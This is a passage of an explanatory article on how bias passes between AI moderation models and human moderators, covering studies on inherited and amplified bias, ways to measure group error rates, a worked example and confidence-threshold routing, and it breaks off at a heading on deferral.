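# Designing human-AI moderation to reduce bias: alternatives to a single AI suggestion

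## How bias passes between an AI system and a moderator

Content moderation means deciding which posts a website or app keeps, hides or removes under its own rules. The largest sites get too many posts for people to read them all, so software does much of the sorting. Older systems are classifiers, programs that score each post for a quality such as "toxicity". Many platforms are now moving to large language models, which receive the moderation policy as written instructions and apply it to each post. *Algorithmic gatekeepers*, a research project of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), found that most platforms use ready-made models instead of building their own. A systematic mistake in one model can therefore appear on many sites at once.

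Moderation usually starts when a post is flagged, either by a user who reports it or by a program that scores it above a threshold the site has chosen. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes what can happen next. Some sites send flagged posts to a person who decides with the score in view, some send only the posts that score close to the threshold, and some let the software remove posts without human review. The person who decides, called the *moderator*, sees the post with a *single suggestion*, which is one AI answer, such as "remove", shown before the decision. The moderator accepts it or does something else.

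Two error rates describe the outcome. The *wrongful removal rate*, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless posts that the site removes. The *miss rate*, or false negative rate, is the share of rule-breaking posts that it leaves up. Bias here means errors that consistently go in the same direction for the same kind of post. For example, a moderator who wrongly removes 3% of harmless posts in standard English and 10% of those in African American English is biased, while one who wrongly removes 5% of harmless posts at random makes mistakes without being biased.

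*Inherited bias* is a systematic error that a model learns from its training labels, or that a person learns from a model. If labellers marked friendly uses of a slur as hateful, the model will tend to flag such uses too, and a moderator who has worked with it for a month may keep removing them when the model is offline. *Amplified bias* is bias that is larger when a person works with AI than when they work alone. For example, a moderator's wrongful removal rate for posts in one dialect might rise from 6% to 12% once AI suggestions appear, while the rate for all other posts stays at 4%. *Introduced bias* was absent when the person worked alone and appears with AI help. For example, a moderator who used to treat an insult to women like the same insult to any other group might start leaving up insults to women because the AI suggests keeping them.

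Automation bias and anchoring both help pass a model's errors on to the moderator. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a moderator may follow an AI suggestion to remove a post that quotes a racist insult, even though the post clearly condemns the insult. *Anchoring* is the tendency to shift one's own answer toward the first answer one sees, whether it comes from a machine or a colleague. A moderator who would have rated a post's severity 3 out of 10 may settle on 6 after seeing an AI rating of 8. A single AI suggestion encourages both biases, and an observer can't easily tell them apart.

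### From people's labels into the model

A classifier learns what counts as a violation from examples that people have labelled, so it can also learn those people's particular standards. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 100,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Ten paid workers had scored each comment for toxicity, and many had given their gender. The researchers built ten classifiers from men's scores, ten from women's and ten from a balanced mix, then tested each one against comments that men, women or both had labelled.

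The classifiers caught 46 to 47% of the comments that men found toxic and 42 to 43% of those that women found toxic. Training on men's rather than women's labels changed these rates by only one point. This is weaker evidence that classifiers inherit bias than the paper's title suggests, though those trained on men's scores did tend to give the most offensive words more weight, and men had on average rated comments as slightly more toxic. There is stronger evidence that the same classifier's miss rate depends on whose labels are used to test it. Binns and colleagues argued that, because people disagree in this way about what is toxic, no moderation classifier can be "neutral".

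The evidence is stronger for dialect, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews it. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that widely used hate-speech datasets associated features of African American English with toxicity, and that models trained on those datasets labelled tweets in the dialect offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect, so at least part of the error came from the labelling. In a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated African American English as more toxic and anti-Black language as less toxic.

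Language models learn from much broader material, but the unequal treatment remains. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four current models in September 2026. It took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a public test set for hate-speech detectors, and filled each with seven groups in turn, changing nothing else: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. All four models looked excellent on the usual measure, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of hateful and harmless sentences classified correctly) above 0.95.

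Wang and Song then compared errors within each template, subtracting a model's average error on the other six groups from its error on the seventh. The model Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. The gap was 4.4 points for DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 for a third model, and there was no clear gap for the fourth. In its written reasons, Hy4 classed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women. A moderator who reads such a reason beside the post sees a plausible argument for leaving it up.

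A better prompt did not fix this. When Wang and Song added a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic, the two larger gaps went to 6.7 and 2.6 points, changes that could be due to chance. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4's gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The sentences are short and artificial, and all four models come from Chinese companies, so the exact figures may not hold for real posts or other vendors' models.

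Wrongful removals follow a different pattern. One of Wang and Song's models wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quote hate speech to challenge it, but at about the same rate for every group. Where wrongful flags did differ between groups, the difference came largely from reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 social media posts containing these words, which members of the communities concerned had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. The systems' agreement with the community's majority ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the slur reclaimed in Black communities, nearly every system scored below zero. The study used older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and newer ones may do better.

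Merely mentioning a group can also be enough to get text flagged. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guardrail models, which screen text for safety, on web sentences that simpler filters had already flagged. The models flagged sentences mentioning transgender people about 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as those mentioning cisgender people. In a smaller sample that deliberately over-represented disputed cases, two student annotators would have kept 91.3% of the sentences the guardrail models flagged. Unfamiliar spelling does not seem to explain the dialect effect. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of filters for image-generation prompts, found that typos of matching size did not account for the penalty on dialect, although some dialects, such as Indian English, faced almost no penalty.

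Whether a service mostly misses hateful text or wrongly flags harmless text depends a good deal on the vendor. In 2024 tests on subtly hateful, partly machine-written sentences, Hartmann and colleagues found that the Perspective API, a widely used scoring service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, missed 75.4% of the hateful sentences and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the rest. Google's own service missed 35.5% and wrongly flagged 39.1%. A moderator would get mistaken reassurance from Perspective and false alarms from Google's service. None of these audits traces a language model's bias to particular labels. Bias inherited from labels is well documented in the older classifiers but is only a plausible explanation for bias in the newer models.

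### From the model into the moderator

The most direct evidence that people adopt a model's errors comes from a laboratory experiment that imitated medical diagnosis. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) showed people pictures of invented tissue samples, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells, and asked whether the patient had a fictitious disease. A sample was positive if most of its cells were a particular colour, which was dark for half of the participants and light for the other half. Everyone practised until they could apply this rule.

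Some participants then worked alone, while others saw a coloured label above each sample, "positive" or "negative", which they believed was an AI's recommendation. The label was right for every mixture of cells except 40% dark and 60% light, for which it was always wrong. In the first two experiments, 10 of the 60 samples had this mixture. In the first experiment, none of these were among the first ten samples, so that participants had time to start trusting the AI.

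Experiment 1 tested 169 psychology students. Experiment 2 tested 199 people recruited online and added 25 samples that everyone judged without the AI's help. Experiment 3 tested 197 people in two phases of 40 samples each. Half of them had the AI's help only in the first phase, and the other half only in the second. The table gives the share of 40/60 samples that each group got wrong.

| Experiment and phase | Group that began with the AI | Group that began alone |
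|---|---|---|
| 1, only phase | 22% (AI on) | 7% (no AI) |
| 2, first phase | 35% (AI on) | 6% (no AI) |
| 2, second phase | 18% (AI off) | 5% (no AI) |
| 3, first phase | 37% (AI on) | 7% (no AI) |
| 3, second phase | 33% (AI off) | 37% (AI on) |

People working alone rarely made this mistake, so the AI introduced the bias. People who had worked with the AI kept making it after the AI was turned off, which is inheritance in the strict sense. The error also spread to samples the AI had never classified. The unaided phases of Experiments 2 and 3 each included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. People who had worked with the AI classified more of these in the direction of its error than people who had not, averaging 2.91 against 2.15 in Experiment 2 and 3.72 against 2.65 in Experiment 3. Vicente and Matute thought it more likely that participants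 had learned a new criterion than that they simply needed time to start looking for themselves again, because errors in Experiment 3 did not fall significantly after the AI was turned off and because people classified the ambiguous samples in the same direction.

Working alone first did not help people resist the AI's bad advice, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. That group's error rate rose from 7% to 37% as soon as they received the advice. Noticing mistakes in the advice was not enough either. In Experiment 2, 58% of the AI-assisted group reported spotting mistakes, as did 80.7% of all participants in Experiment 3. This gives some reason to doubt that a bare warning about AI error would help much.

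This experiment differs greatly from moderation. The participants were not professionals, the task was new to them, and it involved no social group. The unaided phase also came directly after the aided one, so it is unknown whether the effect would last even a few days. On the other hand, participants had a clear rule and could see the evidence against the AI in the picture. Moderators often have neither advantage, because a hate speech policy leaves far more to interpretation than counting cells does.

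*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments, with 1,401 participants, on how bias passes from people into a model and from the model into other people. In the first experiment, 50 people saw arrays of twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on those 5,000 answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new arrays.

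That jump occurs because a small tilt in the labels becomes the best available way to predict them when they contain little other information. A network trained on correct labels, with 3% of them switched towards "sad", ended up with a bias of exactly 3 points. When the labels were random except for the same small tilt, the network classified every array as more sad. In moderation, labels for borderline posts, on which annotators disagree most, come closest to being this uninformative.

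A new group of 50 people then worked with the biased network. They judged each array, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Over 300 trials with it, their *first* judgements, made before they saw its answer to that array, were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% in the last block. Glickman and Sharot call this amplification because a small human bias grew as it passed through the network to new people. Considered alone, the last group acquired a new bias, since it had none at baseline.

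In a parallel chain with only humans, the final group showed no significant shift (51.5%, compared with 50.6% at baseline). People also changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI, but in only 11% of disagreements with another person. When the researchers disguised the AI as a human, or the human as an AI, bias still grew, but less than with an openly presented AI. Both the consistency of the AI's answers and the belief that they came from an AI therefore seem to contribute to the bias.

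A second experiment used moving dots and an algorithm programmed to overestimate rightward motion. People's own estimates drifted to the right, and they underestimated how much the algorithm had influenced them. An accurate algorithm instead made people's own estimates more accurate. The third experiment comes closest to social bias. Participants chose which of six faces, varying in race and gender, most likely belonged to a financial manager. They did this before and after seeing images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. They chose white men 32.4% of the time before seeing the images and 38.2% after, while the choices of a control group that saw abstract patterns did not shift.

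### Back into the model

Bias that a moderator picks up from an AI system can return to the system, because the site may use records of moderators' decisions to train or test the next version of the model. If a moderator accepts a wrong suggestion to remove a harmless post, the record shows a human decision that the post was a violation. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) raises the same worry about labels that annotators make with a language model's help, which can distort the measured performance of the models that supplied the suggestions.

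Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the final group's answers, so it is unknown whether bias keeps growing with each round, levels off or dies out. The outcome probably depends on how many labels come from people who never saw a suggestion.

### Why a human reviewer does not remove the bias

A reviewer can correct most of an AI's mistakes and still do worse than they would without it. This weakens the usual defence of the single suggestion, which is that a person makes the final decision. In Vicente and Matute's Experiment 3, the AI erred on every 40/60 sample, and the people who received its suggestions in the second phase erred on 37% of them. The same people had erred on only 7% when they worked alone.

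A moderator can correct many of a model's errors and still leave more errors for one group than another. Suppose a model wrongly suggests removal for 20% of harmless posts in one dialect and 10% in another, and a moderator catches half of the wrong suggestions in each and adds no errors. The wrongful removal rates fall to 10% and 5%, but speakers of the first dialect still lose harmless posts twice as often. To bring both rates to 5%, the moderator would have to reject three quarters of the wrong suggestions for the first dialect and half for the second, which is hard to do without knowing which dialect the model is biased against. Moderators also have biases of their own, as the studies of annotators found.

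What the human contributes therefore depends on choices that a designer makes, roughly in this order:

1. how to measure the bias of the model, of the moderator and of the two together;
2. which posts get an AI suggestion at all;
3. whether to show one answer, several possible answers, or evidence and counterarguments in place of a verdict;
4. how to word the advice and any warning that goes with it;
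5. whether the moderator gives a judgement before or after seeing the AI's;
6. when the moderator should override the AI;
7. how much accuracy to trade for fairness between groups, where the two conflict;
8. how to check, once the system is running, that it works as intended.

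## Measuring bias before choosing a design

A moderation team can only tell whether AI suggestions have made its decisions more biased if it knows how biased they were without AI. It therefore needs three sets of decisions on the same kinds of post: from moderators working alone, from the AI alone, and from moderators who see the AI's suggestion. For each set, the team calculates the wrongful removal rate and the miss rate separately for every group it is worried about.

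These groups can be the people who write posts or the people whom posts are about. Speakers of a dialect suffer mainly from wrongful removals of their own posts. Women or immigrants, as targets of abuse, suffer mainly when moderation misses abusive posts. A test that covers only writers or only targets will probably overlook one of these harms.

### Building the test set

The test set needs many ordinary posts, because a set of difficult or obviously bad posts can hide a high rate of false alarms. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on random posts, of which human annotators flagged 2.4%. Gemma 3 flagged 28.1% of the same posts with one kind of example in its prompt and 55.1% with another, while Gemini 3.5 stayed below 6% throughout. Nearly all the models scored above 90% on a separate set of moderated posts, so a test on those posts alone would have shown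 little difference between them.

But random posts contain few violations. At a rate of 2.4%, a team would have to label more than 8,000 posts to find 200. Drawing one random sample for the wrongful removal rate and a second sample, richer in violations, for the miss rate takes less labeling. The mix of harmless and violating posts in a sample affects overall accuracy but neither of these rates. The second sample should not come only from posts that the AI flagged, since it would then leave out the violations that the AI misses. If moderators see only flagged posts, the team should also test them on harmless flagged posts, which look more like violations than random posts do.

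At least two people should label each post independently and without seeing the AI's answer. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a way to do this for the "gold" labels that developers use to check AI judges. Experienced raters apply a written standard, and the team measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. A senior expert then settles each disagreement. If raters keep disagreeing about the same standard, the team takes this as a sign that its wording is ambiguous and revises it.

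The raters in that procedure are people such as scholars and specialist journalists. For posts that are in a dialect or contain reclaimed slurs, some raters should belong to the community concerned. Seniority is a poor substitute, because a senior expert who misreads a dialect will settle disagreements wrongly and make the labels look more certain than they are.

Labellers should also see what the moderator would see, such as the earlier messages in a conversation. *Analyzing Norm Violations in Live-Stream Chat* (2023) found that labellers agreed more often, and left fewer cases undecided, when they could read the surrounding chat. Context may matter less for comments that stand alone, since earlier research on slower discussions found few comments whose toxicity depended on it.

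### When the right answer is disputed

Some posts have no agreed answer even after careful labelling. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes tasks with one true answer, which labellers approach with more or less error, from tasks that people can interpret in several coherent ways. Judging toxicity may well be the second kind. A split vote does not show why labellers disagree. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) acknowledges that its own measure of disagreement may reflect either a subtle comment or labellers' mistakes. Asking the same people to label some posts again a few weeks later would help tell these causes apart, because careless mistakes should change more often than considered opinions.

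The labelling form can lose information too. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) proves that when a labeller considers several answers reasonable, making them choose one discards information even if they make no errors. Labellers should therefore be able to tick both "violation" and "harmless" if they consider both reasonable.

Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, score models differently depending on how much human labellers agree on a question. Their labellers answered five questions about each of 300 posts that TikTok had removed, all on a German state election. The labellers agreed well on whether a post was political (alpha 0.81) but poorly on whether it was intolerant (0.48). Where alpha was at least 0.667, the researchers scored models against the majority's answer. Otherwise, they compared the spread of a model's answers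 over five runs with the spread of human answers. Suppose three out of five people call a post intolerant. A model that does so in three of its five runs gets no penalty, while one that does so every time gets a penalty of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. In both model families tested, the largest model matched the human spread on intolerance less well than a medium-sized one.

A moderation team can calculate wrongful removal and miss rates on the posts with an agreed answer, and report only the share removed for disputed posts. Suppose labellers are split about equally on the disputed posts of two groups, and moderators working alone remove half of each group's. If moderators with AI suggestions still remove 50% of one group's disputed posts but remove 65% of the other's, the suggestions have led to unequal treatment, even though nobody can say which removals were wrong. Leaving disputed posts out of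 the test would hide this difference.

Labellers sometimes disagree along group lines, as when speakers of a dialect find a post harmless and other labellers find it offensive. Collecting more labels will not resolve this, so the site has to decide whose reading its policy follows, preferably before it sees which choice makes its system look better.

### Running the comparison

The simplest design is to assign moderators at random to work with or without suggestions, and to assign posts to moderators at random, so that nobody judges the same post twice. Having the same people work with the AI first and then without it is riskier. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistake after it was turned off. This carryover would make the unaided baseline look as biased as the assisted decisions. A team that has used suggestions for a year already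 has this problem. It could compare its moderators with new recruits, or with colleagues from a queue that has no AI, but these people may differ in other ways.

To measure the bias of the AI alone, the team should test the exact model and prompt that it plans to deploy. *Safety-Flag* (2026) swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the prompt and changed nothing else. On one benchmark, the false alarm rate of the small model Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97% to 33%. On another, Gemma 2 9B's false alarm rate fell from 26% to 4%, while its miss rate rose from 6% to 46%. These are old, small models and newer ones may be steadier, but checking takes little effort.

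AI-alone results are needed to tell whether a person improves on the AI, even when a person will always make the final decision. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises the results as showing that combinations typically did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better than people, but tended to beat both where people were better. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a case in which people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Comparing only people with and without AI would have shown the 14-point gain over people alone, but not the four-point loss relative to the AI alone.

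Most of this research measures accuracy and provides little evidence about whom the errors affect. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, warns that judging human-AI pairs on accuracy alone risks unfair results.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a site compares two groups of users, A and B. Each group has 1,000 posts, of which 200 are violations and 800 are harmless. Moderators working alone catch 70% of violations and wrongly remove 10% of harmless posts in both groups. The AI catches 95% of violations in both groups, but it wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts in A and 15% in B.

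Two assumptions describe how the moderator and the AI work together. First, among posts that are violations, and separately among those that are not, the moderator is equally likely to err whether or not the AI errs. Second, when the two disagree, the moderator adopts the AI's answer half the time.

Of the 800 harmless posts in B, the moderator and the AI would both remove 12, only the moderator would remove 68, and only the AI would remove 108. The first 12 are still removed. The AI's advice leads the moderator to keep half of the 68, leaving 34 wrongful removals, and to remove half of the 108, adding 54. The total is 100, or 12.5%, compared with 80 when the moderators worked alone. The same calculation for A gives 4 + 38 + 18 = 60, or 7.5%.

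| | Moderators alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, A and B | 70% | 95% | 82.5% |
| Wrongful removal rate, A | 10% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Wrongful removal rate, B | 10% | 15% | 12.5% |
| Wrongful removals, total | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Accuracy, A | 86% | 95% | 90.5% |
| Accuracy, B | 86% | 87% | 86.5% |
| Accuracy, overall | 86% | 91% | 88.5% |

The suggestions have introduced a bias that the moderators did not have, and the site's usual statistics would not reveal it. Accuracy rises by 2.5 points overall, and it rises in both groups. Wrongful removals fall by 20 in A and rise by 20 in B, so the total stays at 160. In B, accuracy rises only because moderators catch enough additional violations to outweigh the extra wrongful removals, which does not help the people whose harmless posts are removed.

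If *w* is the share of disagreements in which the moderator adopts the AI's answer, the pair's wrongful removal rate is (1 − *w*) times the moderator's rate plus *w* times the AI's. The gap between A and B is therefore 10 points times *w*. This holds even if the moderator and the AI tend to err on the same posts, as long as *w* is the same for all disagreements. Assuming independent errors affects only the number of disagreements, which matters for designs that treat those posts differently.

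Half is a plausible value for *w*, but real values vary a lot. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, people changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI. Using that rate as *w* would make the gap 3.3 points. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports a related measure for specialists who score sleep recordings. The share of the AI's signal they took up had a median of 46% and ranged from 10% to 78%. Two moderators with the same AI could therefore end up with very different biases, and a team average would hide the worse one.

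The example also shows roughly how many posts a test needs. With 800 harmless posts per group, the 5-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about ±3 points. With only 100 per group, the margin is about ±8 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. These margins assume independent decisions, so they are too narrow if a handful of moderators make them all.

### Separating skill from readiness to remove

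A wrongful removal rate can rise because moderators have become worse at telling violations from harmless posts or because they have become readier to remove. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these explanations. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well a person tells violations from harmless posts. The *criterion*, c, measures how much evidence the person wants before saying "violation". Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, calculate them as follows:

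d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the hit rate, the share of violations that the moderator removes. F is the false alarm rate, or wrongful removal rate. Z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.84) is about 1 and Z(0.16) is about −1. A criterion (c) of zero means the moderator misses violations at the same rate as they remove harmless posts. A moderator with a positive c wants more evidence before removing a post than one with a c of zero, and a moderator with a negative c wants less.

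For moderators alone in the example, Z(0.70) is 0.524 and Z(0.10) is −1.282, which gives a d′ of 1.81 and a c of 0.38 in both groups. With the AI, d′ rises to 2.37 for A and 2.08 for B, while c falls to 0.25 for A and 0.11 for B. Moderators with the AI are better at telling violations from harmless posts in both groups, but they also remove posts on less evidence, particularly in B. Wrongful removals fall in A because the greater sensitivity more than makes up for the lower criterion, but they rise in B because the gain in sensitivity is too small to do so.

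A change in c does not prove that moderators have changed their own standards. In the example, their standards stay the same, and c changes only because they adopt some of the AI's answers. To find out whether their standards have changed, a team would have to look at judgements they make without seeing a suggestion. Benk and Miller found in an experiment with word puzzles that real interfaces can shift the criterion with no significant change in accuracy.

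The formulas fail if a moderator catches every violation or never removes a harmless post, because Z(1) and Z(0) are infinite. This happens often with small groups. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) applies the usual correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of posts. A moderator who catches all 20 violations then gets a hit rate of 20.5/21, or 0.976.

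### Political bias behind a steady accuracy score

In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) at the University of Queensland found the same problem in real models. They asked six models to answer a political questionnaire in the role of 200,000 invented people, such as "a socialist advocate" or a conservative politician. For each model, they picked 100 personas with extreme results from each corner of a chart with an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (authoritarian to libertarian). The models then classified hateful and harmless posts in these roles.

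The persona made almost no difference to the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, which was right 78.9% of the time with authoritarian-right personas and 77.9% with libertarian-left ones. But it caught 73.8% of hateful posts with the authoritarian-right personas and 83.5% with the libertarian-left ones. The published figures imply that wrongful flags also rose, from about 20% to 24% of harmless posts. Because the test contained far more harmless posts than hateful ones, the two changes nearly cancelled out in the accuracy score. The signal-detection criterion c, which is lower when a model flags more readily, fell substantially, from about 0.11 to −0.13.

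A second test used 688 hateful Reddit posts about political groups, with personas from the far economic left and right. The larger models tended to catch more of the attacks on their persona's own side. Llama 3.1 70B caught 61% of attacks on left-wingers with left-wing personas and 41% with right-wing personas. For attacks on right-wingers, it caught 63% and 76%. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did not follow this pattern and flagged more attacks on both groups with left-wing personas. Because all the posts were hateful, the test cannot show whether the models also wrongly flagged more harmless criticism of their persona's own side.

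The prompts explicitly told the models to judge by the persona's values, which no sensible site would do, and the models are no longer current. The study is therefore weak evidence that moderation models have a political bias by default, but it is good evidence that a prompt can create one that the accuracy score does not reveal. The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) concludes that neutral arbiters should oversee high-stakes moderation. The studies of annotators give little reason to think that neutral arbiters exist, so a team would do better to measure its overseers' bias too.

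### Changing one cue at a time

Error rates by group show which groups the mistakes affect but not what causes them, because posts from or about different groups differ in other ways too. In Wang and Song's tests, for instance, the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the sentences were identical apart from the group, the excess for those about Black people shrank to 3.6 points, largely because this comparison left out reclaimed slurs.

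The first figure shows how much a group suffers from the model's mistakes, whatever their cause. The second shows whether merely mentioning the group changes the model's decision, which helps a team decide what to fix. To measure this, the team takes a post, changes one cue that should not matter, and checks whether the decision changes.

Such a test needs a control, because any edit can change a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning changed almost as many, 14.1%, so the first figure is not good evidence of gender bias. When the researchers added this kind of control to an earlier study of bias in medical models, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. Even with such a control, they found a clear gender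 bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies. They also recommend measuring the direction of changes, since a model that changes its answers equally often in either direction is unstable rather than biased.

The same method works on people. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) used it to study disputes between consumers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review site similar to Yelp. They took 100 real disputes, each with a consumer's complaint and a merchant's reply, and made altered versions that each had one of ten cues. In some versions, one party cited the platform's rules, linked to an outside authority, threatened consequences, offered or demanded compensation, or used technical terms. Other versions added irrelevant text, changed the tone or swapped the order of the statements.

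The 50 participants were users of such sites, not professional moderators. Each judged 70 disputes on a five-point scale from strong support for the merchant to strong support for the consumer, and saw only one version of any dispute. Half of the participants also saw a suggestion with reasons, supposedly from an AI. The researchers had written these suggestions using the verdicts and arguments of the site's volunteer reviewers. This keeps the quality of the advice constant, but the experiment therefore tests how people respond to good advice with an AI label, not to the errors of a real model.

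Six of the cues moved judgements significantly towards the merchant in at least one half of the experiment. In the table, the effect size is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, and an asterisk marks results with p below 0.05.

| Cue | Effect size, no AI | Effect size, with AI | Average shift, no AI | Average shift, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citing rules | 0.24* | 0.52* | 0.28 | 0.46 |
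| Citing an authority | 0.19 | 0.31* | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Threatening consequences | 0.46* | 0.21* | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Compensation | 0.38* | 0.36* | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Technical terms | 0.24* | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant extra text | 0.27* | 0.25* | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Li and colleagues conclude that AI help weakened most of the biases towards merchants, strengthened the one triggered by citing rules, and introduced one triggered by citing authorities. Interviews suggested that the last two arose because some participants assumed the AI had checked the rules and links. One described the citations as more trustworthy "given the verification by AI", although the links led nowhere.

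The kind of reason also mattered. A third of the suggestions gave reasons for the party they favoured, a third gave reasons against the other party, and a third gave both. Only the second kind had a significant effect, moving judgements towards consumers. Participants said that reasons against the other party exposed flaws they had overlooked, while supporting reasons repeated what they already thought and mixed ones gave them too much to read.

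I would not put much weight on the details. Each half had only 25 people, and the main results do not appear to be corrected for the number of tests. There were 20 tests of cues, plus the separate analyses by age and gender.

The evidence that AI introduced a bias is particularly weak. Citing an authority shifted judgements by nearly the same amount without AI (0.26) as with it (0.30), and the shift with AI reached significance mainly because answers varied less. When Li and colleagues directly compared judgements with and without AI, only the disputes with a threat differed significantly. AI appeared to strengthen the rule-citing bias by a larger amount, but the direct comparison does not confirm that effect either.

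The study also had no neutral edit to serve as a control. The closest was irrelevant text, such as a remark about a broken lift, but this moved unaided judgements towards the merchant more than citing rules or using technical terms did. The study also compared all ten cues with the same unaltered disputes, so if participants happened to be slightly generous to consumers on those, every cue would appear to favour merchants. Some cues arguably should matter, since a merchant who offers a refund may be behaving more reasonably than one who does not.

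The paper contains some numerical errors too. Its main text gives the same t value, 4.375, for citing rules and citing authorities with AI help, which fits neither effect size. The appendix has plausible values of 5.077 and 3.08. For arguments against the other party, the reported effect size of 0.514 is nearly twice what the t value and sample size imply, and the appendix doesn't resolve this. The summary lists six biases ("four alleviated and one eliminated", plus one amplified), but participants without AI showed only five. It seems to count the bias from technical terms twice, as both alleviated and eliminated.

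A moderation team can use this method and avoid most of these problems. It should choose cues that its policy clearly treats as irrelevant, include a neutral edit of similar length, and decide in advance which few cues to test. The main result should be the difference between a cue's effect with AI and its effect without AI, because a significant effect in only one condition does not show that the AI changed the cue's effect.

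## Choosing which posts get an AI suggestion

The AI can decide on a post alone, a moderator can decide after seeing the AI's suggestion, or the AI can give no answer and leave the post to a moderator, which is known as *deferral*. A site that shows a suggestion on every post uses only the second option.

If moderators follow good and bad advice equally often, as in the worked example with groups A and B, then the moderator or the AI, whichever is more accurate on a given type of post, would do at least as well alone. Moderators with suggestions can do better than either alone only if they follow correct suggestions more often than incorrect ones. Suggestions may also make sense where the AI is more accurate but the site wants a person to be responsible for the decision.

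Suggestions are probably least useful on posts where the AI is unsure, because they can still influence the moderator. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study of deferral by Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues, in which people who saw the model's prediction anchored on it. A sensible default is to let the AI settle clear cases, pass unclear ones to a moderator without a suggestion, and show suggestions only where a test has found that they help.

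### Confidence thresholds

Many moderation models score each post from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break the rules. The simplest way to route posts is to set two cut-offs. For example, a site might keep posts that score below 0.10, remove those above 0.95 and send the rest to a moderator. Raising the upper cut-off reduces wrongful automatic removals, and lowering the lower one reduces the number of rule-breaking posts that the site keeps without review. Both changes give moderators more work.

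A standard rule sets the cut-offs by weighing wrong decisions against human reviews. If a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1 and a human review as a loss of *c*, the AI should decide only when its confidence is at least 1 − *c*. For example, if a review counts a tenth as much as a mistake, the AI needs 90% confidence. The rule depends on the AI being right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, which a team has to check on its own posts.

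Classifiers can give high scores to posts that are not hateful or toxic. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the 0.5% of tweets that the best trained classifiers scored highest for hate. On average, 38% of these were offensive but did not target a protected group. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) applied a model trained on Wikipedia comments to Reddit. Even with a cut-off of 0.93, only 58% of the comments the model flagged were toxic. According to a 2024 report by X, cited in *HateBuffer* (2025), software alone handled only 0.25% of the posts flagged for hate speech.

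### Learning to defer

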